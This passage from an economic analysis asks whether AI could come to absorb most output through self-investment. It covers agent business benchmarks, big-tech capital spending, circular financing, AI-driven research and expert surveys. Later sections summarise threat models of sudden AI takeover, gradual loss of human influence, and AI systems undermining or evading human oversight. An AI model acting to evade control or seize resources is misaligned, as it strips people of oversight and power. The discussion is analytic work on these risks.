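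*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated profits with the real price of computing. Each agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, aiming to maximise its net assets. Customer demand follows sales records from real machines, but Shi and colleagues assumed how prices affect it. For comparison, they ran a simple program with fixed rules for ordering, restocking and pricing.

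| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Growth per dollar of computing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Simple program | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the largest computing bill, about $240, but still earned roughly 160 times that amount, at about 7 yuan to the dollar. Most of the profit came from having 20 machines in good locations, which the simulation supplied, so the result is weak evidence that agents can easily support themselves. The simple program earned more than four of the five models, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat it by about 98,000 yuan ($14,000).

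The agents also got worse at making money. Their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of 15 runs. One DeepSeek agent paid 35 yuan for a visit to restock a machine with four items, though the machine had made about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

Competition would reduce the profits further. In a July 2026 contest described by TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 against rival agents, compared with about $11,200 when it ran a vending machine alone. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 instead of $9,600. This was a single round, but the lower profits fit Korinek's population model, in which machines multiply until the last one earns only its upkeep. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that the prompt sets a charge of $100 for every million tokens an agent writes. This gives agents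 a reason to economise on computing, although both the bill and the income are imaginary.

Real businesses provide better evidence, and so far it is mostly negative. Anthropic's Project Vend made money in most of its later weeks, but people stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and rescued the agents from bad deals. The customers were mainly Anthropic staff, and the company gives no figure for computing costs.

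Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000, two human employees and a lease at $7,500 a month. The money would cover about 13 months' rent if none of it went to wages or stock. The founders say they want to learn where the agent fails, not make a profit.

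In the most direct test, in late 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

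Many businesses that people start would also have lost money in their first three days. The agents in this trial could not earn a quick profit from nothing, but a year-long trial might turn out differently. No agent in these real businesses has yet been shown to pay for its own computing without human help.

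## Present-day data: how much of the economy already goes into building AI

Four American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta), their customers, and the investors who lend to them currently pay for most of the computing that AI agents use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital expenditure, here mainly investment in data centres and their servers, at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in 2024. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

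Three of the four now spend more than they take in. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was about minus $45 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The first two columns of numbers below come from Fitzgerald and the third from Finance.ua.

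| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, third quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45 | 170 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

The combined plan for 2026 equals a little over 2 percent of American GDP (roughly $32 trillion) and about a sixth of American business investment. These are rough measures of AI's share. The total includes data centres built abroad and Amazon's purchases of warehouses and delivery vans, but it leaves out all other spenders, including SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027.

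In 2024 the four companies' spending was less than 1 percent of GDP. If the share kept growing by about 60 percent a year, it would pass half of GDP in less than seven years. But companies that have already used up their cash flow could continue at that pace only if AI earned far more or investors lent far more.

### Investment and consumption

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, calls this equipment AI equipment, but the category also includes office computers, telephone networks and medical instruments.

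If information processing equipment makes up between 2 and 3 percent of GDP, its 37.4 percent growth added between 0.7 and 1.1 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth. This overstates the effect, because many of the chips come from abroad and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so an imported server adds nothing in the quarter when it arrives. Consumer spending grew 3.8 percent and makes up about two-thirds of the economy, so it added about 2.5 points.

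Consumption therefore grew slightly faster than output. In the self-investment scenario it would grow much more slowly than output, so this is the most direct evidence that the American economy is not yet moving towards that scenario. A single quarter is weak evidence, but this one included record spending on data centres.

Consumption and business investment could both outgrow GDP partly because imports made up the difference. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* puts the trade deficit at an annual rate of about $1.3 trillion, adjusted for inflation, and attributes most of its rise to computer chips. A country can build more data centres without consuming less if it imports the equipment on credit, but the world as a whole can't do this. AI hardware and related products now make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according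 to The Straits Times' *AI has potential to lift global growth by half a percentage point*.

The National Memo also argues that AI is supporting consumption. Total wages rose by only 0.6 percent after inflation over the past year, too little to explain the growth in spending. More likely, households that own shares in technology companies are spending some of their gains. In that case, average consumption could keep rising while the typical household's consumption hardly changed. This would fit Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 1, in which the owners of AI consume much of what it earns, better than Stage 2.

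### What households compete for

Investment in housing fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed out home building, whereas Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both could be right, because heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates for everyone. The interest rate on ten-year government debt has risen about one percentage point in a year. According to The National Memo, most observers attribute most of this rise to AI spending, but investors may instead expect the central bank to keep its rate higher. If mortgage rates rose by as much, a family borrowing $400,000 would pay about $4,000 more interest in the first year.

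The evidence is stronger for workers and materials. The National Memo cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and investment in other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent, and laptop buyers such as schools now compete with data centres for some of the same components.

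Electricity is the input that households most obviously share with AI. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put their share at 4.4 percent in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028.

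Data centres can raise or lower household electricity bills. Much of the cost of a power grid is fixed, so a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing that cost. Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle found that, up to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But where power plants are scarce, a new customer drives up the price for everyone. The independent monitor of PJM, a power market that covers all or part of 13 states, calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the market's 67 million residents, although businesses pay part of it.

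AI already uses some resources that people would otherwise use, and some households pay more as a result. The amounts are still small compared with total consumption, and new construction can eventually ease most of these shortages, unlike the shortages in Korinek's population model.

### Circular financing

Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in November 2026 that the world economy was "standing on one leg on the AI leg". She feared that a sudden loss of confidence in AI would damage growth and financial stability. She also worried about circular financing, in which technology companies invest in AI developers that use the money to buy chips and computing from those investors.

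Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory, although no outside customer has paid for anything. This does not inflate GDP, because the chips are real and statisticians count them only once. But the chipmaker's sales do not show whether anyone will pay for what the chips produce. Wilkins (2026) makes the same point about the industry as a whole in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*.

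Georgieva put such arrangements at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. The IMF's October 2026 stability report, as summarised in Al Bayan's *صندوق النقد* (2026), identifies 14 publicly announced deals since 2023, with about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. In return, the AI developers have promised to buy $1.4 trillion of chips and services. Even if they spent all the money from these deals on those purchases, they would still need about $450 billion from customers or new investors.

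The IMF's report also describes a "wrong-way risk", quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*. If an AI laboratory failed, a chipmaker that had invested in it would lose its investment and a large customer at the same time. According to UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* (2026), American shares fall by 20 percent in the IMF's adverse scenario, and by 2028 world output is 1.1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

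The warning is milder than its headline suggests. In April the IMF wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". In November Georgieva said the total was "not a huge size", though it had increased rapidly, and described recent market movements as orderly. The image of one leg also fits the American figures poorly, since consumer spending added more to growth than computing equipment did.

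Circular financing looks like the loop in *Ascended Economy*, where a mine and a robot maker sell to each other without human customers, but money constantly leaves the present loop. Chipmakers pay engineers and foreign factories, laboratories pay salaries and electricity bills, and lenders expect interest. The loop needs new money from outside every year, and much of the building would stop without it. Georgieva fears this outcome, which is almost the opposite of the self-investment scenario, where the machine economy would carry on whatever human investors thought of it.

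### AI that helps to build AI

An AI laboratory can use its computers to serve customers or to develop the next model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on running models for users. Only about a tenth of the research computing went into the final training of models that OpenAI released, and the rest went into experiments. Most of OpenAI's computing was therefore already going into making better AI, which is normal for a young research company. A drug company, for example, spends nearly everything on research until it has a drug to sell. The estimate also predates much of the growth in OpenAI's paying customers.

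AI now does part of this research itself. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories, which benefit from impressive numbers, so all of these figures are self-reported:

- Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.
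- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers whom the evaluation group METR surveyed gave estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times for themselves.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code is not the same as more progress.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time. Claude models from 2025 did so 50 percent of the time.
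- OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it may still be small.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Their condition is

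return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. When algorithms become three times as efficient, the score rises by about 7 points.

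For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, because the next tripling takes three times the effort. That is about 15 percent more research per point. The best available estimate is about 9 percent per point, which would make research only about 1.9 times as productive. The rest has to come from more people and more chips.

The 9 percent comes from spreading Anthropic's fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and even that falls short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration now, but they do not rule it out in the near future. An average over 16 points also hides any recent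 increase, and the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate this carefully, but their data are poor, with almost no direct evidence on how much a better model adds to research. They also point out that shortages of computing power or data could weaken the feedback later.

The result is weaker evidence about self-investment than it may seem, because self-investment doesn't require acceleration. An AK economy can put nine-tenths of its output into machines while growing at a constant rate. The calculation also leaves out, by design, the economic loop in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. That loop matters more for this scenario, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of the laboratories' spending.

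Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much more useful to anyone else. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A narrow acceleration would come close to diverting resources if laboratories kept paying for it. But because AI that helps nobody else has few customers, the laboratories would need investors who were willing to wait.

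### Korinek's early signs

In his September 2018 slides, Korinek listed several developments that would be consistent with machines absorbing more of the economy's resources.

His examples of machine inputs that become more expensive were programmers and land in Silicon Valley. Today chips, construction workers and reserved power plants are better examples, and all have become scarcer or more expensive. But any large building programme has this effect. Building railways quickly, for example, would also have raised the price of iron and the wages of labourers.

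Wages have probably fallen as a share of American output over the past year. After inflation, they rose by 0.6 percent, while GDP grew by about 1.4 percent in the last two quarters alone. But the labour share began to fall decades before companies could usefully replace workers with AI, so globalisation, weaker unions and more powerful employers are at least as plausible as causes as AI is.

**Machine goods that get cheaper faster than human goods.** Korinek expects the goods machines use to fall in price relative to the goods people consume. Official data now show the reverse, with computer prices rising at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter and consumer prices at 2.1 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). The result changes if we measure the price of AI ability instead of the price of computers. At the rate of progress that Cunningham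 and colleagues use, a given level of AI ability needs only a third as much computing as it did a year earlier. Even with computers 13 percent more expensive, training a model of the same ability would cost about 60 percent less.

**Resources piling up in technology firms.** This is the clearest sign. Large technology companies' third-quarter profits rose by about a fifth from a year earlier to $142 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The companies are spending their earnings on data centres and also borrowing heavily. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The people and pension funds that own those bonds have a legal claim on part of what the data centres earn, so humans still have a stake in these resources.

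Most of the signs are therefore present, but they are weak evidence that AI is taking over the economy. Each has at least one ordinary explanation, and Korinek found them in the economy of 2018, when language models could barely write a coherent page and AI could not yet do much work.

### An ordinary boom or a drift

All this can be read as an ordinary investment boom, in which the companies have good reason to expect paying customers. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud computing services in the third quarter. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Google's cloud sales roughly doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief says demand still exceeds supply. Investors also punish disappointing results, as when Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent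 in a day after its sales and earnings missed forecasts.

Cloud sales are an imperfect measure of human demand because AI laboratories are among the largest buyers. Bret Jensen, an investment analyst quoted in Common Dreams, says that half of the new infrastructure is for OpenAI and Anthropic. When a laboratory rents servers with an investor's money, the cloud company records a sale even though no household or ordinary business has yet paid for anything.

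Investors in servers also have less time to earn back their money than investors in railways, who could wait decades for passengers. About two-thirds of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to last six years. If it kept spending on these at today's rate, after six years all of that money would go on replacing old equipment.

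On the other reading, the boom shows how resources could shift towards AI without anybody choosing it. Each company builds because its rivals do, and a data centre gets electricians who might have wired a block of flats because its owner can pay more. This is an early, small-scale case of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

People can still stop some data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. But the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion in total, which the four largest companies now spend in about five weeks.

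The first reading fits the present figures better. Consumption is growing, the building depends on outside money, and most of that money comes from people who want it back with a profit. But the two readings don't exclude each other, since a boom that began by serving people could later come to serve mainly AI. Data over several years could tell them apart:

| Measure | If it is an ordinary boom | If the economy is drifting towards self-investment |
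|---|---|---|
| Source of AI companies' revenue | Mostly households and the firms that serve them | Mostly other AI companies and their suppliers |
| Investment after several years of poor sales to people | Falls sharply | Continues out of AI companies' own earnings |
| Research's share of computing | Falls as the number of customers grows | Stays high or rises |
| Cash paid out to owners | Rises once the building slows | Stays low while profits grow |
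| A typical household's consumption | Rises with output, perhaps after a delay | Stands still while output grows |

The second measure is the most informative, because a boom has to stop without human customers only if it depends on them. It also takes the longest to observe. When Alphabet reported the results that sent its shares down, it still expected to increase its capital expenditure significantly in 2027. But its cloud sales had just doubled, so this was hardly a test of whether investment would continue without customers.

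Revenue would be easier to track if AI companies reported separately what they sell to their own investors, to other AI companies and to everyone else. Laboratories could also publish how they divide their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the share spent on running models.

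## Surveys and stated positions: how seriously economists and safety researchers take it

Economic data cannot yet distinguish an ordinary boom from a drift towards self-investment by AI, and none of the main surveys of economists and AI researchers appears to include a direct question about such a drift. Respondents have instead forecast when machines will outperform people, how fast the economy will grow and whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

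The probability of the scenario is the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance that its output then bypasses people. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2060. The scenario has a probability of 3 percent if they put the chance that its output will then bypass people at 5 percent, and 30 percent if they put it at 50 percent.

Surveys contain many estimates related to the first probability and almost none of the second. Davidson's rough guess about gradual disempowerment comes closest to the second, but it only compares that outcome with other disasters and leaves out the version in which a few satisfied owners stay in control.

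### When machines could do the work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

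The researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a combined estimate of 2047 from a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

The date depends heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 answer for every task. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the size of the gap. The self-investment scenario needs mines and factories that run without people, so 2042 isn't obviously the better guide to when it could begin.

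The answers were also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them. It probably sampled too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew from. If those people expect faster progress than other researchers, a more complete and recent sample would give earlier forecast dates.

### What counts as a catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18 percent. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25 percent or higher.

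Some versions of the self-investment scenario would fit this description. Most respondents would probably call it a severe loss of power if AI systems permanently controlled the economy and people could do nothing about it. They might not if people grew richer while their share of the economy shrank. If a few human owners reinvested everything, humans would still be in charge, however badly everyone else fared. The 10 percent also includes disasters unrelated to the economy, such as an engineered virus. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the scenario's probability.

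Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the research, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. That justifies asking the question, but the missing detail still limits what anyone can learn from the answers, since someone who fears a virus and someone who fears an economy of data centres could both answer 10 percent.

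Other surveys define catastrophe differently:

- The MIT AI Risk Initiative questioned more than 270 experts. As NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent if developers add no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even a crash in AI investment could cause losses on that scale.
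- The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others considered it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.
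- The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked in spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. A machine economy that left people alive but powerless would not count.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Any of these dangers could be their reason, so their views on policy don't settle the matter either.

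### A survey that compared scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe might come about, and 75 replied. Their summary of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), covers scenarios including takeover by a single superintelligent system, takeover by many systems that seek influence, war and misuse.

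One of their scenarios, taken from an essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, was gradual. In it, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and people slowly lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to self-investment. But an economy could pursue measurable goals by selling people things that are bad for them, so respondents who thought Christiano's scenario likely did not necessarily expect the economy to stop producing for consumers.

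Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely. Their answers also assumed that some catastrophe would occur, so they do not show how likely any of these scenarios is overall.

Clarke and colleagues warn that the scenarios overlap and that readers should treat the results only as a rough guide. Self-investment, for example, could follow either a sudden takeover or a slow loss of control. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and four years before *Gradual Disempowerment* described the slow loss of control in detail.

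Survey results depend on who responds. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom found in 2012–2014 that people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20 percent, compared with about 7 percent among technical researchers. People who think the subject is silly may also be less likely to reply. Clarke and colleagues had a much better response rate than AI Impacts, but they deliberately chose people who worked on AI risk.

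### What economists forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for numerical forecasts. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

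Respondents forecast the American economy twice: once taking everything into account, and once assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this case a probability of 14 percent. Their median forecasts were:

| Measure | 2025 | 2050, everything considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
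|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who work or look for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Care and service workers, share of workforce | 46% | 52.5% | 57.1% |

Even with rapid progress, these economists expect more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, most of them in jobs that serve other people. This is far from an economy that mainly produces machines for use by other machines. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023.

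AI professionals expected faster growth, at 5.3 percent, in the rapid case. The economists' median forecast for that case greatly understates their uncertainty. Their combined forecasts imply about a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 8.4 percent.

None of this contradicts the growth models, because the rapid case falls short of transformative AI. In that case, machines surpass people at most tasks rather than essentially all of them, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay the use of AI's capabilities. They note that *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 under the stronger condition that AI can broadly replace human labour.

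The sample is a further limitation. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI professionals, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, but they could not correct for everything that distinguishes people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts.

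Such results are also easy to misread. FRI runs a separate panel of experts called LEAP, whose average member expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. FRI originally presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims are different. If every member were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

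Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This is their most useful result for the scenario, because if the same is true of self-investment, better forecasts of AI progress would resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

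A forecast of the labour share would be more relevant to the scenario than a forecast of GDP. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question called *Labor share of gross domestic income in the US*, but only 29 forecasters have answered it. Even a good forecast of the labour share would not show how the owners of capital used their income.

### What economists assume about owners

Korinek has urged business and government leaders to take seriously AI's power to transform the economy. He told the Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible". His later work is just as conditional. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explicitly assumes, for the sake of clarity, that AI will match people at all cognitive work and that robots will soon do the same for physical work.

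In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes the method as scenario planning. He and Suh compare business as usual with transformative AI that arrives in five or in twenty years, so that policymakers can look for measures that work reasonably well in every case. Korinek and Lockwood model Stage 2 for the same purpose, which shows that they consider it worth preparing for, but not that they expect it.

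Like Korinek, other economists take this possibility seriously. Restrepo, Hadfield and Koh, and Korinek and Lockwood wrote papers for a volume on transformative AI organised by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The papers describe very different outcomes, from lasting wages in Restrepo's model to a market in which AI produces only AI in Hadfield and Koh's.

Other economists expect people to remain the main consumers. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas, who now directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, emphasised goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people offered much more real money for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print.

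Philip Trammell, the other guest, expects people to spend most of their money on new things that machines make. He imagined a Mongolian economist in the distant past predicting that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. If Trammell is right, the labour share could fall close to zero even though people would consume everything the machines make.

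Patel then raised the possibility that some owners will always want more capital. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but prefers to build more data centres. A few such people could eventually own most of the capital, as in the argument from ownership.

Trammell agreed, and pointed out that people like this have always existed. Their heirs squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them, which kept those fortunes from taking over the economy. That safeguard would disappear if owners lived much longer or left their wealth to trusts that kept reinvesting it. Trammell also described two motives other than greed for accumulating without limit. People may want to outspend rivals for political or religious influence, or to create as many happy beings as possible, perhaps as computer simulations.

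Imas replied that rich people usually accumulate wealth to be admired, and then buy things or build libraries. He also expects the return on capital to fall once people have enough of what machines produce, which would encourage owners to spend. But he had no answer to the argument that wealth could become so concentrated that a few exceptions would be enough.

Trammell added a point about prices that does not arise in the AK economy, which has only one good. Suppose a robot can turn itself into 100 robots within a year, a return of almost 10,000 percent. If a robot costs as much as 100 haircuts now but only 1.05 haircuts next year, an owner who waits can buy 105 haircuts instead of 100, so the return for someone who wants haircuts is only 5 percent.

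Very fast growth in machines therefore doesn't necessarily give owners a strong reason to postpone consumption, which is a good objection to the idea that high returns alone would keep people reinvesting forever. The objection is weaker for owners who want the robots themselves, and their demand would also stop the price of robots from falling so fast.

Acemoglu disagrees at an earlier step, about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues report that in 2024 he estimated that realistic near-term use of AI would raise productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points a year, leaving productivity about 0.7 percent higher after a decade than it would be without AI. He reasoned that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. His estimate depends on what AI could do at the time, and it is of little use for predicting an economy where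 machines can do everything. He also thought the labour share would probably fall as productivity rose, so he did not expect workers to benefit much even from modest progress.

### What safety researchers fear

Some safety researchers expect people to lose control of AI suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if developers build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die, because the AI will come to pursue goals other than those specified in training. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers a 10 percent chance of this within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. He mentions engineered viruses and cyberattacks as possible means.

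An economy that reinvests in itself could follow such a takeover but would not cause it. The AI would take land and power plants directly instead of outbidding people for them. Someone who considers this the main danger has little reason to study taxes on AI capital, because no government would be left to collect them.

Critch and Kulveit and colleagues instead fear that people will gradually lose influence. They think the details of ownership, wages and taxes matter a great deal.

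The two fears are compatible, and Christiano's essay, which supplied the gradual scenario in the 2021 survey, also described a sudden one. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If he is right, a takeover could happen long before the gradual scenario had time to unfold.

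Many researchers, including the Nordic respondents who found the evidence for catastrophe very weak, reject both fears. Van Erven thinks that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent harms already happening. Davidson doubts only the gradual version, and worries about concentrated power as well as takeover.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about 30 governments, was published in January 2025. It distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Passive loss of control could lead to self-investment if people let AI systems decide how to use the profits. Neither category includes cases where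 human owners choose self-investment.

The main positions compare as follows:

| Position | Held by | AI that can do nearly all work | Who uses most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may become final users | Korinek, Korinek and Lockwood | Assumed | People or machines, depending on ownership and taxes |
| People remain the consumers | Imas | Considered possible | People, although perhaps only a few |
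| Modest effects | Acemoglu in 2024 | Not expected soon | People |
| Sudden takeover | Yudkowsky and Soares | Expected | AI, after people have lost control |
| Gradual loss of influence | Kulveit and colleagues | Assumed | Increasingly AI |
| Concentrated power | Davidson | Assumed | Whatever a few owners choose |

### Why the two fields reach different answers

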